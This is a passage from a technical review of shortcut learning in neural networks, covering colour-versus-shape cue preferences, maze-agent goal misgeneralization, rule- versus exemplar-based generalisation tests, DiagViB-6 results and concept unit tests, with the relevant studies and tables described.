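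Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, studied networks' answers rather than their activations. They trained networks to sort simple figures on a black background into three classes. Each class had its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so any one of these attributes was enough to predict the class perfectly. They then tested the networks on images that mixed attributes from different classes, and scored the answers against each attribute in turn. A network that relies only on colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3%, the same as guessing, for each of the other attributes.

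Scimeca and colleagues trained a plain feedforward network, a 20-layer ResNet and a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. All three relied on colour far more than on any other attribute. The feedforward network and the transformer scored near 100% when judged by colour and at chance when judged by any other attribute, while the ResNet also learned a little about the other attributes. Results varied little across 10 random initialisations. When they removed colour as a predictor, size took its place, so removing one shortcut from a test may just lead a network to use another.

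One study explained colour's advantage by its simplicity. For each attribute, it looked for the smallest ResNet that could fit the labels with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, and none of the networks tested could fit it. Earlier theoretical work suggests that randomly chosen weights are exponentially more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one. If so, far more settings of the weights report colour than report orientation, and training is more likely to end at a setting that reports colour.

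To test this, they took networks that had learned a particular attribute, added random changes to the weights and trained them again on the ambiguous images. Networks that had learned colour returned to it even after large changes. Those that had learned other attributes moved towards colour as the changes grew. Shape was more stable than size in this test, although size is simpler by parameter count. The explanation fits colour and orientation, at the two extremes, better than the attributes in between. The counts also measure what is simple for a ResNet, which is close to what availability means.

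None of these experiments included number as an attribute. They make it likely that a network trained on the perfectly matched disc images would rely on colour, but how likely depends on details such as the choice of colours. Scimeca and colleagues used white, red, green and blue, which are very easy to tell apart. Four similar shades of grey could give a different result.

### Maze agents and the random seed

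An apparent preference for colour can also depend on how the computer encodes colour. Di Langosco and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train agents to find a yellow line in a maze. When later offered a yellow gem and a red line, the agents reliably went to the gem. They seemed to have learned to go to the yellow object rather than to the line.

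Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this behaviour by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They found that shrinking the original images for the agent made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time, so the two objects differed in availability for reasons unrelated to colour. They redrew the objects in pure colours and made other changes that cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes.

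The researchers first trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sequence of mazes. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference and were just as good at finding their way as the others. When the line was green, many agents went to the line and others still went to the gem. If the agents were matching colour, it's hard to see why a green line would attract them more than a red one.

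Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on the agent's input, which has three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow object is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue one, so an agent can find it using red, green or both. Training favours none of these options, and agents trained with different seeds use different ones. In another set of 100 agents, trained against a black background, roughly equal numbers preferred a red line and a green line when offered both.

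Channel choice only partly explains which object an agent prefers. An agent that used only the green channel would see a green line and a yellow gem as equally bright, so a preference for the line must come from something else, perhaps its shape. Across the 100 agents, a preference for green lines over red ones accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Some agents behaved quite differently from the rest. Of another 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

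The random seed mattered much less in the study by Scimeca and colleagues, probably because colour was so much easier to extract than the other attributes. The red and green channels are almost equally available, so small random differences in training can decide which one the network learns. A preference seen in one run may therefore result from the seed rather than the architecture, and a researcher has to train with several seeds to find out.

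### People and networks on the same task

People also ignore attributes that predict the label, although not the same ones as networks. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and convolutional networks to sort unfamiliar figures into five classes. Each figure was made of coloured patches grouped into segments, whose arrangement gave the figure its overall shape. In every experiment, shape and one other attribute each predicted the class perfectly. The other attribute was the location of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole figure.

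When the attribute added to shape was patch location, segment colour or patch size, the 25 participants in each experiment relied on shape. When Malhotra and colleagues scattered the segments and left only the added attribute, participants scored 20–24%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Only when colour covered the whole figure did some participants rely on it, with 13 using mainly colour and 12 mainly shape. Few if any learned both. An ideal statistical learner would have learned both attributes in every experiment.

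Malhotra and colleagues then made shape less reliable by including it in only 80% of the training images, while the other attribute remained fully reliable. When the other attribute was patch location, segment colour or patch size, people still relied on shape and scored at chance on the other attribute. When it was whole-figure colour, the number of people who relied on shape fell from 12 to 7. The networks had relied more on the other attribute from the start and now used it almost exclusively. Even a network already trained to favour shape did so.

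Competition from shape is not the main reason people missed these attributes. When no shape predicted the class, participants scored 99% using whole-figure colour and 52% using patch size, but were still at chance with segment colour and patch location. Other groups of 10 people did no better on the last two, even when told which attribute to look for and shown each image for three seconds instead of one. The networks learned all four attributes.

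Availability therefore depends on the learner, so a designer can't judge it from the images alone. A patch that no participant could use was an easy cue for a network. People and networks could both use whole-figure colour, the form colour takes in the disc images. The comparison is limited because the participants had a lifetime of experience with solid objects, and Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge that they could not match every condition between people and networks.

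### Whether more training or weight decay removes a shortcut

Networks sometimes switch from one attribute to another during training, though no participant in these experiments did. The standard training loss for classifiers may help predict when this happens. For each image, training raises the output for the correct class with a strength equal to one minus the probability the network already assigns to that class.

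When colour matches number in 90% of the disc images, a network that so far uses only colour stops changing how it uses colour once it gives the matching number a probability of 0.9. More confidence in colour would help on the matching images as much as it would hurt on the others. But every image still pushes the network towards using number, with a strength of 0.1 if the colour matches and 0.97 if it doesn't. If colour always matches, the network can keep becoming more confident in colour until its errors nearly vanish, along with the push towards number.

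Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, report results that fit this account. They added a coloured border to the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and varied how often the border matched the class. After 200 passes through the data, a small convolutional network scored 78.2% on images without borders if the border had matched the class 50% of the time, 58.5% if it had matched 95% of the time, and 10.2%, about the same as guessing, if it had always matched.

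Exceptions to the shortcut can lead a network to switch to the other attribute, but the network can also memorise them. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found a switch on a two-class version of Coloured MNIST, where colour dominated early in training and the digit later. They measured shortcut bias with pairs of images that share a digit class but differ in colour, and pairs that share a colour but differ in digit class. A network that follows the digit scores 0, and one that follows colour scores 1. Random noise in the pixels increased the bias, although the noise carried no information about the label. Using smaller batches (fewer images for each weight update) reduced it.

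In Li and colleagues' theory, updates computed from the whole training set favour the shortcut, while the noisier updates from small batches (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD) favour the intended attribute. The theory assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each attribute. By contrast, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) finds that when the label is defined by an exclusive-or, the two attributes interact during training, and the simpler spurious one competes with the intended one and eventually suppresses it. The shortcut always dominates when the spurious correlation is at its strongest. Whether small batches help may therefore depend on how separately a network processes the two attributes, which a designer usually can't know in advance.

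Truong and Truong propose weight decay as the force that makes networks abandon shortcuts. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. They argue that a shortcut concentrates its predictions in a few large weights, so its squared norm (the sum of the squared weights), *V*_shortcut, is larger than the squared norm *V*_intended of a solution that uses the intended attributes. If each step shrinks the squared norm by a constant fraction, the delay before the switch is proportional to

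(1/ηλ) · log(*V*_shortcut / *V*_intended)

where η is the size of each training step and λ is the strength of the decay. Too little decay should leave the shortcut in place, an intermediate amount should produce a delayed switch, and too much should prevent learning.

The paper's explanation of why training reaches the shortcut first has a gap, because it relies at one point on the assumption that the shortcut has the smaller norm. The results are also mixed. The table gives accuracy on images without borders after training with a 95% match.

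| Network | Weak decay | Intermediate decay | Strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 58–69% | 55–58% | 26–44% |
| ResNet-18 without normalisation | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-18 with batch normalisation | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |

Both versions of ResNet-18 did best with intermediate decay, as predicted. The small network did at least as well with weak decay as with intermediate decay, although its norm kept growing under weak decay and the theory predicts that the shortcut persists in that case. At one intermediate setting, the small network still relied heavily on the border at the end of training. Truong and Truong's score for this reliance was 0.7, compared with 1.0 when the border always matched. The predicted relation between the delay and the strength of the decay did not hold on these images either.

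A shrinking norm is also an unreliable sign that a network has switched. With another form of normalisation, the squared norm of ResNet-18 fell by 67% from its peak, about as much as with batch normalisation, but its accuracy without borders was only 50.5%. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst group of images stayed between 7% and 9% whatever the decay. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the label was smiling and the suspect attribute was blond hair. Accuracy for the worst group there fell from 89% to 87% as the decay increased.

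## Training and test sets that show which attribute was learned

Researchers can find out which attribute a network has learned by leaving one combination of attributes out of training and testing the network on it. The other combinations in the training set affect how much researchers can learn from the result. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) adapts an experiment from cognitive psychology that keeps the test the same and changes only the training set.

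### One test and three training sets

Each object in the experiment is a diamond or a circle and is green or purple. Green objects have the label "dax" and purple objects the label "fep", whatever their shape. Colour is therefore the meaningful attribute, and shape is a possible confound. The held-out combination is a green circle, which the learner must label "dax" or "fep".

Dasgupta and colleagues distinguish two kinds of learner. A rule-based learner uses as few attributes as it needs to fit the training labels. An exemplar-based learner compares the new object with whole training examples, using all their attributes, and chooses the label of the most similar ones. The table shows the make-up of each training set and how a learner would label the green circle.

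| Training set | Green diamonds (dax) | Purple diamonds (fep) | Purple circles (fep) | Answer using only colour | Answer from comparing whole examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 50% | 0% | 50% | dax | either |
| Zero shot | 50% | 50% | 0% | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | 50% | 25% | 25% | dax | either |

In the cue-conflict set, colour and shape both predict the label perfectly, as number and colour do when each number of discs has its own colour. A learner that uses only shape would answer "fep", which is consistent with the training data. Dasgupta and colleagues expect people to give this answer because people tend to name objects by shape. An exemplar-based learner would favour neither label, since the green circle shares its colour with one training example and its shape with the other.

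The zero-shot set contains only diamonds, so shape cannot predict the label. A green circle has the same colour as the green diamonds but shares neither colour nor shape with the purple ones, so both kinds of learner answer "dax". The set therefore doesn't distinguish the two kinds of learner, but it shows whether a learner has learned colour and can apply it to an unfamiliar shape.

Partial exposure adds purple circles to the zero-shot training set. Shape now predicts the label fairly well, because the rule "diamond means dax, circle means fep" is right for 75% of the training images. But shape alone cannot fit all the data, since green and purple diamonds have different labels. A rule-based learner learns that colour determines the label and calls the green test circle "dax", as people typically do. An exemplar-based learner favours neither label, as in the cue-conflict condition, because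 the green circle shares its colour with the green diamonds, its shape with the purple circles, and nothing with the purple diamonds.

The partial-exposure set does not quite prove that "dax" is the correct label for the missing combination of colour and shape. The three combinations that occur fit both "green objects are dax" and "only green diamonds are dax". They rule out shape as the sole basis for the label, but a learner still needs a preference for simple rules to choose colour alone.

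### Feature-level bias and exemplar-versus-rule propensity

Dasgupta and colleagues compute two scores from the three conditions. Let *A* be the average accuracy on green circles, counting "dax" as correct, for models of one type trained in a given condition.

feature-level bias = *A*(cue conflict) − 0.5

exemplar-versus-rule propensity = *A*(zero shot) − *A*(partial exposure)

Feature-level bias runs from −0.5 for a learner that always follows shape to 0.5 for one that always follows colour. Exemplar-versus-rule propensity is 0 for a rule-based learner, because adding purple circles doesn't change its answer. A higher value means that the purple circles made it worse at labelling green ones. The accuracies in this example are invented:

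| | Cue conflict | Zero shot | Partial exposure | Feature-level bias | Exemplar-versus-rule propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 30% | 95% | 92% | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| Network B | 30% | 95% | 55% | −0.20 | 0.40 |

Both networks rely more on shape than colour when the two fit the training data equally well. Network A almost entirely stops using shape when it no longer fits the training images, but network B does not. A cue-conflict test alone would not have shown this difference.

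The two scores are partly dependent. An exemplar-based learner that gives colour and shape equal weight would score 100% after zero-shot training and 50% after partial exposure, which gives a propensity of 0.5. To reach a propensity near 1, a learner must label nearly every green circle "fep" after partial exposure, so it must also give shape more weight than colour.

An accuracy of 50% is ambiguous too, because a model that splits its answers between two similar examples scores the same as one that guesses. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, distinguished the two cases by adding a third label with its own examples. A guessing model would sometimes choose the third label, whereas a model that compares examples would split its answers between the other two.

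### Why one correlation figure does not describe a dataset

Researchers often summarise a confounding attribute by its correlation with the label. Let π₀ be the proportion of purple objects that are circles, and π₁ the proportion of green objects that are circles. If the two labels are equally common, the correlation between purple and circle is

ρ = (π₀ − π₁) / (2√(β(1 − β))), where β = (π₀ + π₁)/2

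Under partial exposure, π₀ is 0.5 and π₁ is 0, so β is 0.25 and ρ = 0.25/√0.1875 ≈ 0.58. Other ways of filling the two-by-two table give the same figure:

| Green diamonds | Green circles | Purple diamonds | Purple circles | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 0.58 |
| 45% | 5% | 17% | 33% | 0.58 |
| 37.5% | 12.5% | 8.75% | 41.25% | 0.58 |

Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks on fillings like these. The correlation had not changed, but accuracy on the test combination was much higher than after partial exposure and close to the zero-shot level. They conclude that exemplar-versus-rule propensity measures something other than sensitivity to a correlation.

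This comparison has a weakness. The alternative fillings include green circles, so that combination is no longer held out, and networks can be expected to do better on it. The designer cannot avoid this while keeping the correlation fixed, because with no green circles the formula reduces to ρ = √(π₀/(2 − π₀)), which equals 0.58 only when π₀ is 0.5. Partial exposure is therefore the only filling with equally common labels, a correlation of 0.58 and no green circles. The comparison still shows that the correlation does not capture which combinations occur, and that networks generalise differently depending on which do.

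The same problem affects attempts to reduce a correlation. Either removing purple circles until π₀ is 0.32 or adding green circles until π₁ is 0.1 lowers the correlation to 0.44. In a simple artificial task, Dasgupta and colleagues report that adding the missing combination led to more rule-based answers than removing examples did, although they state the opposite in one sentence of their appendix. They found no clear difference on photographs.

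### Results on points, text and photographs

Dasgupta and colleagues first checked their scores on points in a plane, with one coordinate for each attribute. The coordinates were interchangeable, so no model had a reason to prefer one, and accuracy after cue-conflict training was exactly at chance. They could then compare models whose way of generalising they already knew:

- A linear model, which separates the labels with a straight line, had a propensity of zero.
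- A Gaussian process, which predicts a label from a point's similarity to the training points, had a high propensity. The propensity rose further when only very close points counted as similar.
- Small neural networks fell in between. Widening a network with one hidden layer raised its propensity.

Giving the linear model the product of the two coordinates as an extra input made it partly exemplar-based too. Adding L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to exactly zero, brought its propensity back to zero. The score therefore behaves as intended when the right answer is known.

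The next experiment used film reviews from the Internet Movie Database. The label was whether a review was positive or negative, and the possible confounding attribute was whether it contained the word "film". A small recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, scored 19.7% on the held-out combination after cue-conflict training, so it mostly classified reviews by the word. It scored 84% after zero-shot training but only 30.1% after partial exposure. The feature-level bias was −0.3 and the propensity was 0.54. A network with no bias toward either attribute would have scored about 50% after partial exposure, so this network's bias toward the word probably caused much of the drop.

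Dasgupta and colleagues trained ResNets of many sizes on CelebA photographs, using six pairs of attributes, such as whether the person was male and whether the mouth was open. Accuracy was never significantly better after partial exposure than after zero-shot training. Propensity varied with feature-level bias, but a line fitted to the results gave a positive propensity even at zero feature-level bias, so a preference for the easier attribute did not account for the whole effect. Network size made no difference.

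Discarding some training data can therefore improve a network's accuracy. Blond men are rare in CelebA, so the dataset resembles partial exposure. A small ResNet trained to recognise men classified 60% of blond men correctly when its training set included blond women, and 75% when it did not. When the task was to recognise blond hair, removing men with other hair colours from the training set raised accuracy on blond men from 50% to 68%.

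Not every network generalises like this. Chan and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on lists of numbers with two attributes. When the models learned the examples during training, they always followed the one predictive attribute (rule-based generalisation). When the examples came in the input with the question, the models compared whole examples and split their answers evenly (exemplar-based generalisation). A language model with 70 billion parameters, given descriptions of coloured shapes in its input, was partly rule-based, while one with 1 billion was almost purely exemplar-based. When neither attribute was more predictive, the large model relied more on colour than on shape.

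These language models date from 2022. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) tested later models that accept both images and text. It found a hint that Gemini 1.5 relied more on shape when the examples varied in colour, and more on colour when it was consistent. This would be expected if the model treated variation in an attribute as evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

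### Adding counterexamples in DiagViB-6

A two-by-two table allows only one intermediate case between cue conflict and a full set, with one combination added. The *DiagViB-6* benchmark (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) uses larger tables, so a designer can add counterexamples gradually. Each image shows one handwritten digit on a grey background and has six attributes: position, hue, lightness, scale, shape (which digit it is) and texture. The program can set each attribute independently, which gives 54,000 combinations.

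Each experiment uses two attributes with three values each, giving a table of nine combinations. The network has to report one attribute, and the other may be confounding. The remaining four attributes vary at random. Six attributes give 30 such tasks, and Eulig and colleagues repeated each with five random choices of values.

A training set can contain a shortcut opportunity, a generalization opportunity, or both. A shortcut opportunity exists when an attribute other than the intended one predicts the label. A generalization opportunity exists when some training images break that link, so a network could discover that the other attribute does not determine the label. For example, if every 2 is blue, while 3s and 4s are equally often red and green, colour identifies the 2s but cannot distinguish 3s from 4s.

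Training sets range from those where each value of the reported attribute occurs with only one value of the other, as in cue conflict, to those where all nine combinations are equally common. Between these extremes, Eulig and colleagues added counterexamples by either including one, two or three more whole combinations and testing on those still missing, or including every combination but keeping the mismatched ones rare. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy, averaged over the five possible confounding attributes, on test images that break the original link or, in the last column, on all combinations. Guessing would score 33%.

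| Attribute to report | No counter-examples | One added combination | Two added | Three added | Mismatches in 5% of images | All equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hue | 74% | 83% | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Lightness | 57% | 71% | 76% | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| Shape | 41% | 51% | 64% | 76% | 99% | 100% |
| Scale | 33% | 47% | 59% | 62% | 93% | 99% |
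| Texture | 2% | 8% | 17% | 19% | 39% | 62% |

Scale's average accuracy of 33% without counterexamples combines very different results for different pairs. When hue was the confounding attribute, accuracy on scale was 1%, so other pairs must have scored far above 33%. The average therefore does not mean that the network was guessing. Adding combinations raised accuracy on scale with hue to 19%, 42% and 53%.

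Rare mismatches helped much more. With hue as the confounding attribute, accuracy on shape rose from 0% to 98% when 5% of the training images had mismatched hues and shapes. But this test is easier, because the network was trained on labelled examples of the combinations in the test, whereas a network trained on added combinations had none. Each training set had 43,740 images, so 5% is about 360 images of each mismatched combination if they were evenly spread. High accuracy after rare mismatches therefore shows that the network learned to label those combinations, but not that it would label a new one correctly.

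Counterexamples for some classes helped little with others. In the dataset where every 2 is blue, the 3s and 4s show that colour does not determine the digit, but ResNet-18's accuracy on 2s in other colours was hardly better than it would have been without them. Averaged over all confounding attributes, the gain for shape was 2 points, with a standard deviation of 5. Only lightness improved noticeably (by 27 points), and its results varied widely. Varying the colours in images of three and four discs might therefore do little to stop a network from relying on colour to recognise images of one disc, if those are always red.

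In DiagViB-6, ResNet-18 used position more readily than hue, and hue more readily than shape and scale. Scimeca and colleagues had found that networks tend to use colour over other attributes, but their images did not offer position as a possible shortcut. The order in DiagViB-6 depended partly on earlier training. A ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, more often used hue as a shortcut for position.

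Later work supports the emphasis on combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reports controlled experiments in which generalisation to new combinations depended on the variety of the training data rather than the amount. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports the same for programs that generate images. With the total number of images fixed, training on more combinations of colour and shape raised accuracy on the combinations left out of training, but more images per combination did not. When the training set covered 75% of the combinations, the programs produced the right colour and shape for all the others.

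These findings seem to conflict with the result that networks did better on blond men after the designer removed a combination. But partial exposure also covers 75% of its table. With only two values per attribute, the one combination it adds to the zero-shot set creates a new correlation between shape and label. In a larger table, added combinations can weaken an existing correlation, as they do in DiagViB-6. Neither the number of combinations nor the correlation therefore fully describes a dataset.

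### What a cue-conflict answer measures

Cue-conflict training data do not determine which attribute is correct, so a network's answers show only which one it relies on. An accuracy of 1% for scale paired with hue in DiagViB-6 therefore means that the network relied on hue, not that it failed to learn a rule the data determined. Partial exposure is a fairer test of whether a network can reject a confounding attribute, because that attribute gives the wrong answer for some training images.

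Cue-conflict answers need careful scoring even when they are used to measure preference. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends the method that Scimeca and colleagues used, which calculates a separate accuracy for each attribute.

In the best-known cue-conflict test, from 2019, Robert Geirhos and others used software to give one photographed object the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed these images to networks trained on ordinary photographs and found that convolutional networks mostly classified them by texture. The standard score is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either shape or texture.

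*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that is right about shape 8% of the time and texture 2% of the time gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. The usual procedure also considers only a small set of classes, so if a network's first choice is "rabbit" and rabbits are not in the set, its second choice counts as its answer. In many of the images, even people find one of the two attributes hard to recognise. The apparent preference also depends on the procedure. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), Tartaglini, Vong and Lake changed the images and the task to resemble tests used with children, and networks preferred shape.

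The attribute a network prefers when attributes conflict may also differ from the one it relies on when they agree. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured reliance by suppressing one attribute at a time in ordinary photographs. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture and 92% when they removed colour. It kept only 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts the shapes of an object's parts. They conclude that the network relied mainly on these local shapes. They acknowledge that shuffling also creates artificial edges, which may themselves lower accuracy.

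Synthetic images avoid some of these problems because the program can draw any shape in any colour without blending two photographs. The designer still has to choose how prominent each attribute is, so the result applies only to the colours and shapes in the test.

### Whether answers to unfamiliar images are informative

A held-out combination lies outside the training distribution, so a network's response to it may not reflect the rule the network follows on familiar images. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) raises this objection to methods that remove parts of an input to find out which parts a model needs. It proposes including such altered inputs in training, with their original labels, so that they become familiar. A test designer cannot do the same with the held-out combination, because adding green circles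 labelled "dax" to the training set would train the network on the answer to the test.

Some unfamiliarity in the test images is unavoidable, because rules that agree on every training image can only give different answers on other kinds of image. But a designer can limit it by including each attribute value somewhere in training, so that only the pairing is new. Partial exposure does this, since the learner has already seen both green objects and circles.

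The results from Dasgupta and colleagues also count against unfamiliarity as the main explanation for the errors. The network that classified film reviews scored 84% after zero-shot training, when the word "film" was new to it, and 30.1% after partial exposure, when the word was familiar. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the score should have been lower after zero-shot training. The errors came from what the network had learned about the word.

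In DiagViB-6, the networks' answers are evidence that they were following an attribute. Each image has three possible answers, so a network that answered arbitrarily would match each attribute about a third of the time. Instead, a network that scored near 0% on one attribute when another was confounding generally scored near 100% when the two swapped roles. Lightness paired with position was an exception.

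The objection applies more strongly to the images with swapped textures. Kim and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, when free to choose any class, identified the shape in only 4% of these images and the texture in 21%. Most answers matched neither, so a score based only on the matching answers covers a small and possibly unrepresentative part of the networks' behaviour.

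## Classes defined by several attributes, with and without colour

In most of the experiments so far, one attribute determines the label. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, defined each class by three attributes to test whether a network that names the class correctly also represents and uses those attributes. They took their criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued in his 1998 book *Concepts* that concepts apply to things in the world, have other concepts as parts and act as mental causes. They used four tests to check whether the labels are right, whether an attribute is represented the same way in every class, whether each attribute can be removed separately, and whether removing one changes the network's answer.

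### Eighteen classes and eighteen colours

Each image shows a group of figures with a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a stroke (clean or fuzzy). Each of the 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations is a class with an invented name. A "dax" is a horizontal group of clean ovals, a "blick" has rectangles instead, and a "slup" differs from a dax only in layout. The training set has 1,000 images of each class. The attribute-only baseline, the accuracy from knowing one attribute and guessing the others, is 17% for layout or shape and 11% for stroke.

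In the colour version, each class has its own colour, which appears with probability 5.6%, 90%, 99% or 100%. The other 17 colours share the remaining probability equally. At 5.6% (1 in 18), all colours are equally likely, so colour does not help predict the class. At 99%, a class has about 10 mismatched images, too few to include all 17 other colours. At 100%, the label could mean either the combination of three attributes or the colour.

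For the test images, Lovering and Pavlick drew 1,000 sets of background settings, such as the positions and sizes of the figures, and rendered each set in all 18 classes. Two images from the same set form a matched pair if they differ in one attribute. They treated colour as another background setting, so a network that used only colour would give all 18 images in a set the same answer and get one right.

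They tested five encoders, the part of a network that turns an image into activations. Three were already trained: a ResNet trained on ImageNet, and a ResNet and a Vision Transformer from CLIP, a system trained to match images with captions. These three were frozen, meaning their weights did not change. The other two, a ResNet and a small convolutional network, started from random weights and were trained on the 18 classes. For each encoder, a linear classifier, the class readout, predicted the class from the encoder's output.

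### Accuracy with and without the colour link

The networks scored about 98% on the images without the colour link. When colour matched the class 99% of the time, the pretrained encoders scored about 75%, compared with 5.6% for guessing. When colour always matched, they still classified by the intended attributes about half the time. The encoders trained from scratch scored lower. Lovering and Pavlick conclude that pretraining makes networks favour shape over colour, where "shape" loosely covers all three intended attributes.

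Freezing the pretrained encoders may explain part of their advantage. A frozen encoder produces the same activations for an image whatever the colours in the training set, so only the class readout can learn the link between colour and class. An encoder trained from scratch on the coloured images can also lose information about shape, as Hermann and Lampinen observed. Training the pretrained encoders further on the coloured images would show how much of the advantage remains without freezing.

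Lovering and Pavlick also showed 150 people three examples of each class and asked them to classify new images. Across 1,500 answers, the majority label matched the true one 63% of the time. Many errors involved clean and fuzzy strokes, which are hard to tell apart in the small images. Someone who recognised layout and shape perfectly but guessed the stroke would be right half the time. Lovering and Pavlick argue that such errors don't mean people lack the concept, since a person can mistake a cat for a skunk and still have the concept of a cat.

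The study apparently had no colour condition, so there is no human score to compare with the networks' 75%. When Malhotra and colleagues tested participants with whole-figure colour, about half relied on it, so people might do no better than the pretrained networks on the fully matched images.

### Whether a drop means that the concept is missing

Lovering and Pavlick give a similar defence of the networks. They argue that a drop under confounding is compatible with having the right concepts, because a learner with explicit symbols could show the same drop. Their example is naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies the evidence from each attribute:

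*P*(class | image) ∝ *P*(class) · *P*(layout | class) · *P*(shape | class) · *P*(stroke | class) · *P*(colour | class)

Consider a dax in the blick colour. At a 99% match, that colour has a probability of 0.99 for a blick and 0.01/17 for a dax, so it favours "blick" by 1,683 to 1. At 90%, the odds are 153 to 1. (Lovering and Pavlick put the effect down to the prior, but all classes are equally common, so it comes from the last factor.)

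The argument only works if perception is imperfect. A learner that never mistook an oval for a rectangle would give "blick" a probability of zero, and no colour evidence short of a perfect match could change that. Suppose instead that the evidence for each of the three attributes favours the true value over any alternative by 200 to 1. The table shows what naive Bayes would output when it perceives all three correctly. The first column compares the true class with the class that has the image's colour.

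| Attributes that differ | Number of colours | Odds for the true class, ignoring colour | Answer at 90% match | Answer at 99% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (same class) | right | right |
| 1 | 5 | 200 to 1 | right | wrong |
| 2 | 8 | 40,000 to 1 | right | right |
| 3 | 4 | 8,000,000 to 1 | right | right |

Allowing for errors of perception, this learner would score about 98% without the colour link and 71% at a 99% match, close to the pretrained networks' 98% and 75%. The figure of 200 is invented, so the resemblance shows only that the argument can work. The argument works less well at a 100% match, because naive Bayes would give unseen pairings of class and colour zero probability, unless it reserved some for them, and would follow colour on every image. The pretrained networks, however, followed the intended attributes about half the time.

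Pavlick (2022) supports the general point in a talk, *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks*, noting that compositional systems can make mistakes and that priors often outweigh evidence in symbolic ones. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, likewise say that a network may fail a valid test because it lacks the representations or because it has them but cannot use them. They think only inspecting its internals can show which.

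Even so, the defence applies only to the component concepts. A naive Bayes learner trained on the coloured images has intact concepts of "oval" and "horizontal", but its concept of "dax" includes a colour. The drop is therefore still evidence that the network has not learned the intended class.

### Tests that would separate the two explanations

The table suggests a test that needs no new training. If a network combines evidence as naive Bayes does, its errors should occur mostly on images whose colour belongs to a class that differs from the correct class in only one attribute. A network that classifies by colour alone would be wrong equally often whether the classes differ in one attribute or three.

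A second test uses the class scores for matched images of an oval and a rectangle, with each pair rendered in several colours. In naive Bayes, changing the oval to a rectangle while keeping the colour fixed shifts the log-odds between "dax" and "blick" by the same amount in every colour, because shape and colour contribute separate terms. A network with no information about shape would show no shift, and one that had memorised particular pairings of shape and colour would probably show a shift that varied with colour.

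For encoders trained from scratch, refitting only the class readout on images with random colours would show whether the encoder still represents the intended attributes after training. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports close to optimal accuracy when decoding the intended attribute on a coloured version of MNIST, even from networks that had scored 0% on their worst group. The paper limits this finding to correlations below 100%, or to intended attributes not much more complex than the confounding one.

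A network may still rely on the confounding attribute after refitting, even if its accuracy is good. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) examined networks trained on photographs of skin lesions, some of which also showed a coloured patch. After refitting, one influential unit responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when both were present. Researchers therefore have to repeat the matched-pair test after refitting.

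### Finding and removing the parts

The second of the four tests checks whether the encoder represents "vertical" the same way in a group of ovals as in a group of rectangles. Lovering and Pavlick trained linear probes on the encoder's output for some classes and tested them on others. In the harder version, a layout probe was trained on three classes that differed only in layout, such as dax, surp and slup. In the easier version, it was trained on 15 classes and tested on the remaining three.

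All the encoders passed. Probes scored above 99% on the classes used to train them and around 75% on new classes in the harder version, where guessing would give 33% for layout and shape and 50% for stroke. Scores were higher in the easier version.

For the third test, they removed one attribute from the activations and checked whether the probes for the others still worked. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to recognise the attribute and then deletes the direction *w* that the classifier uses from the activations *h*:

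*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*) *w*

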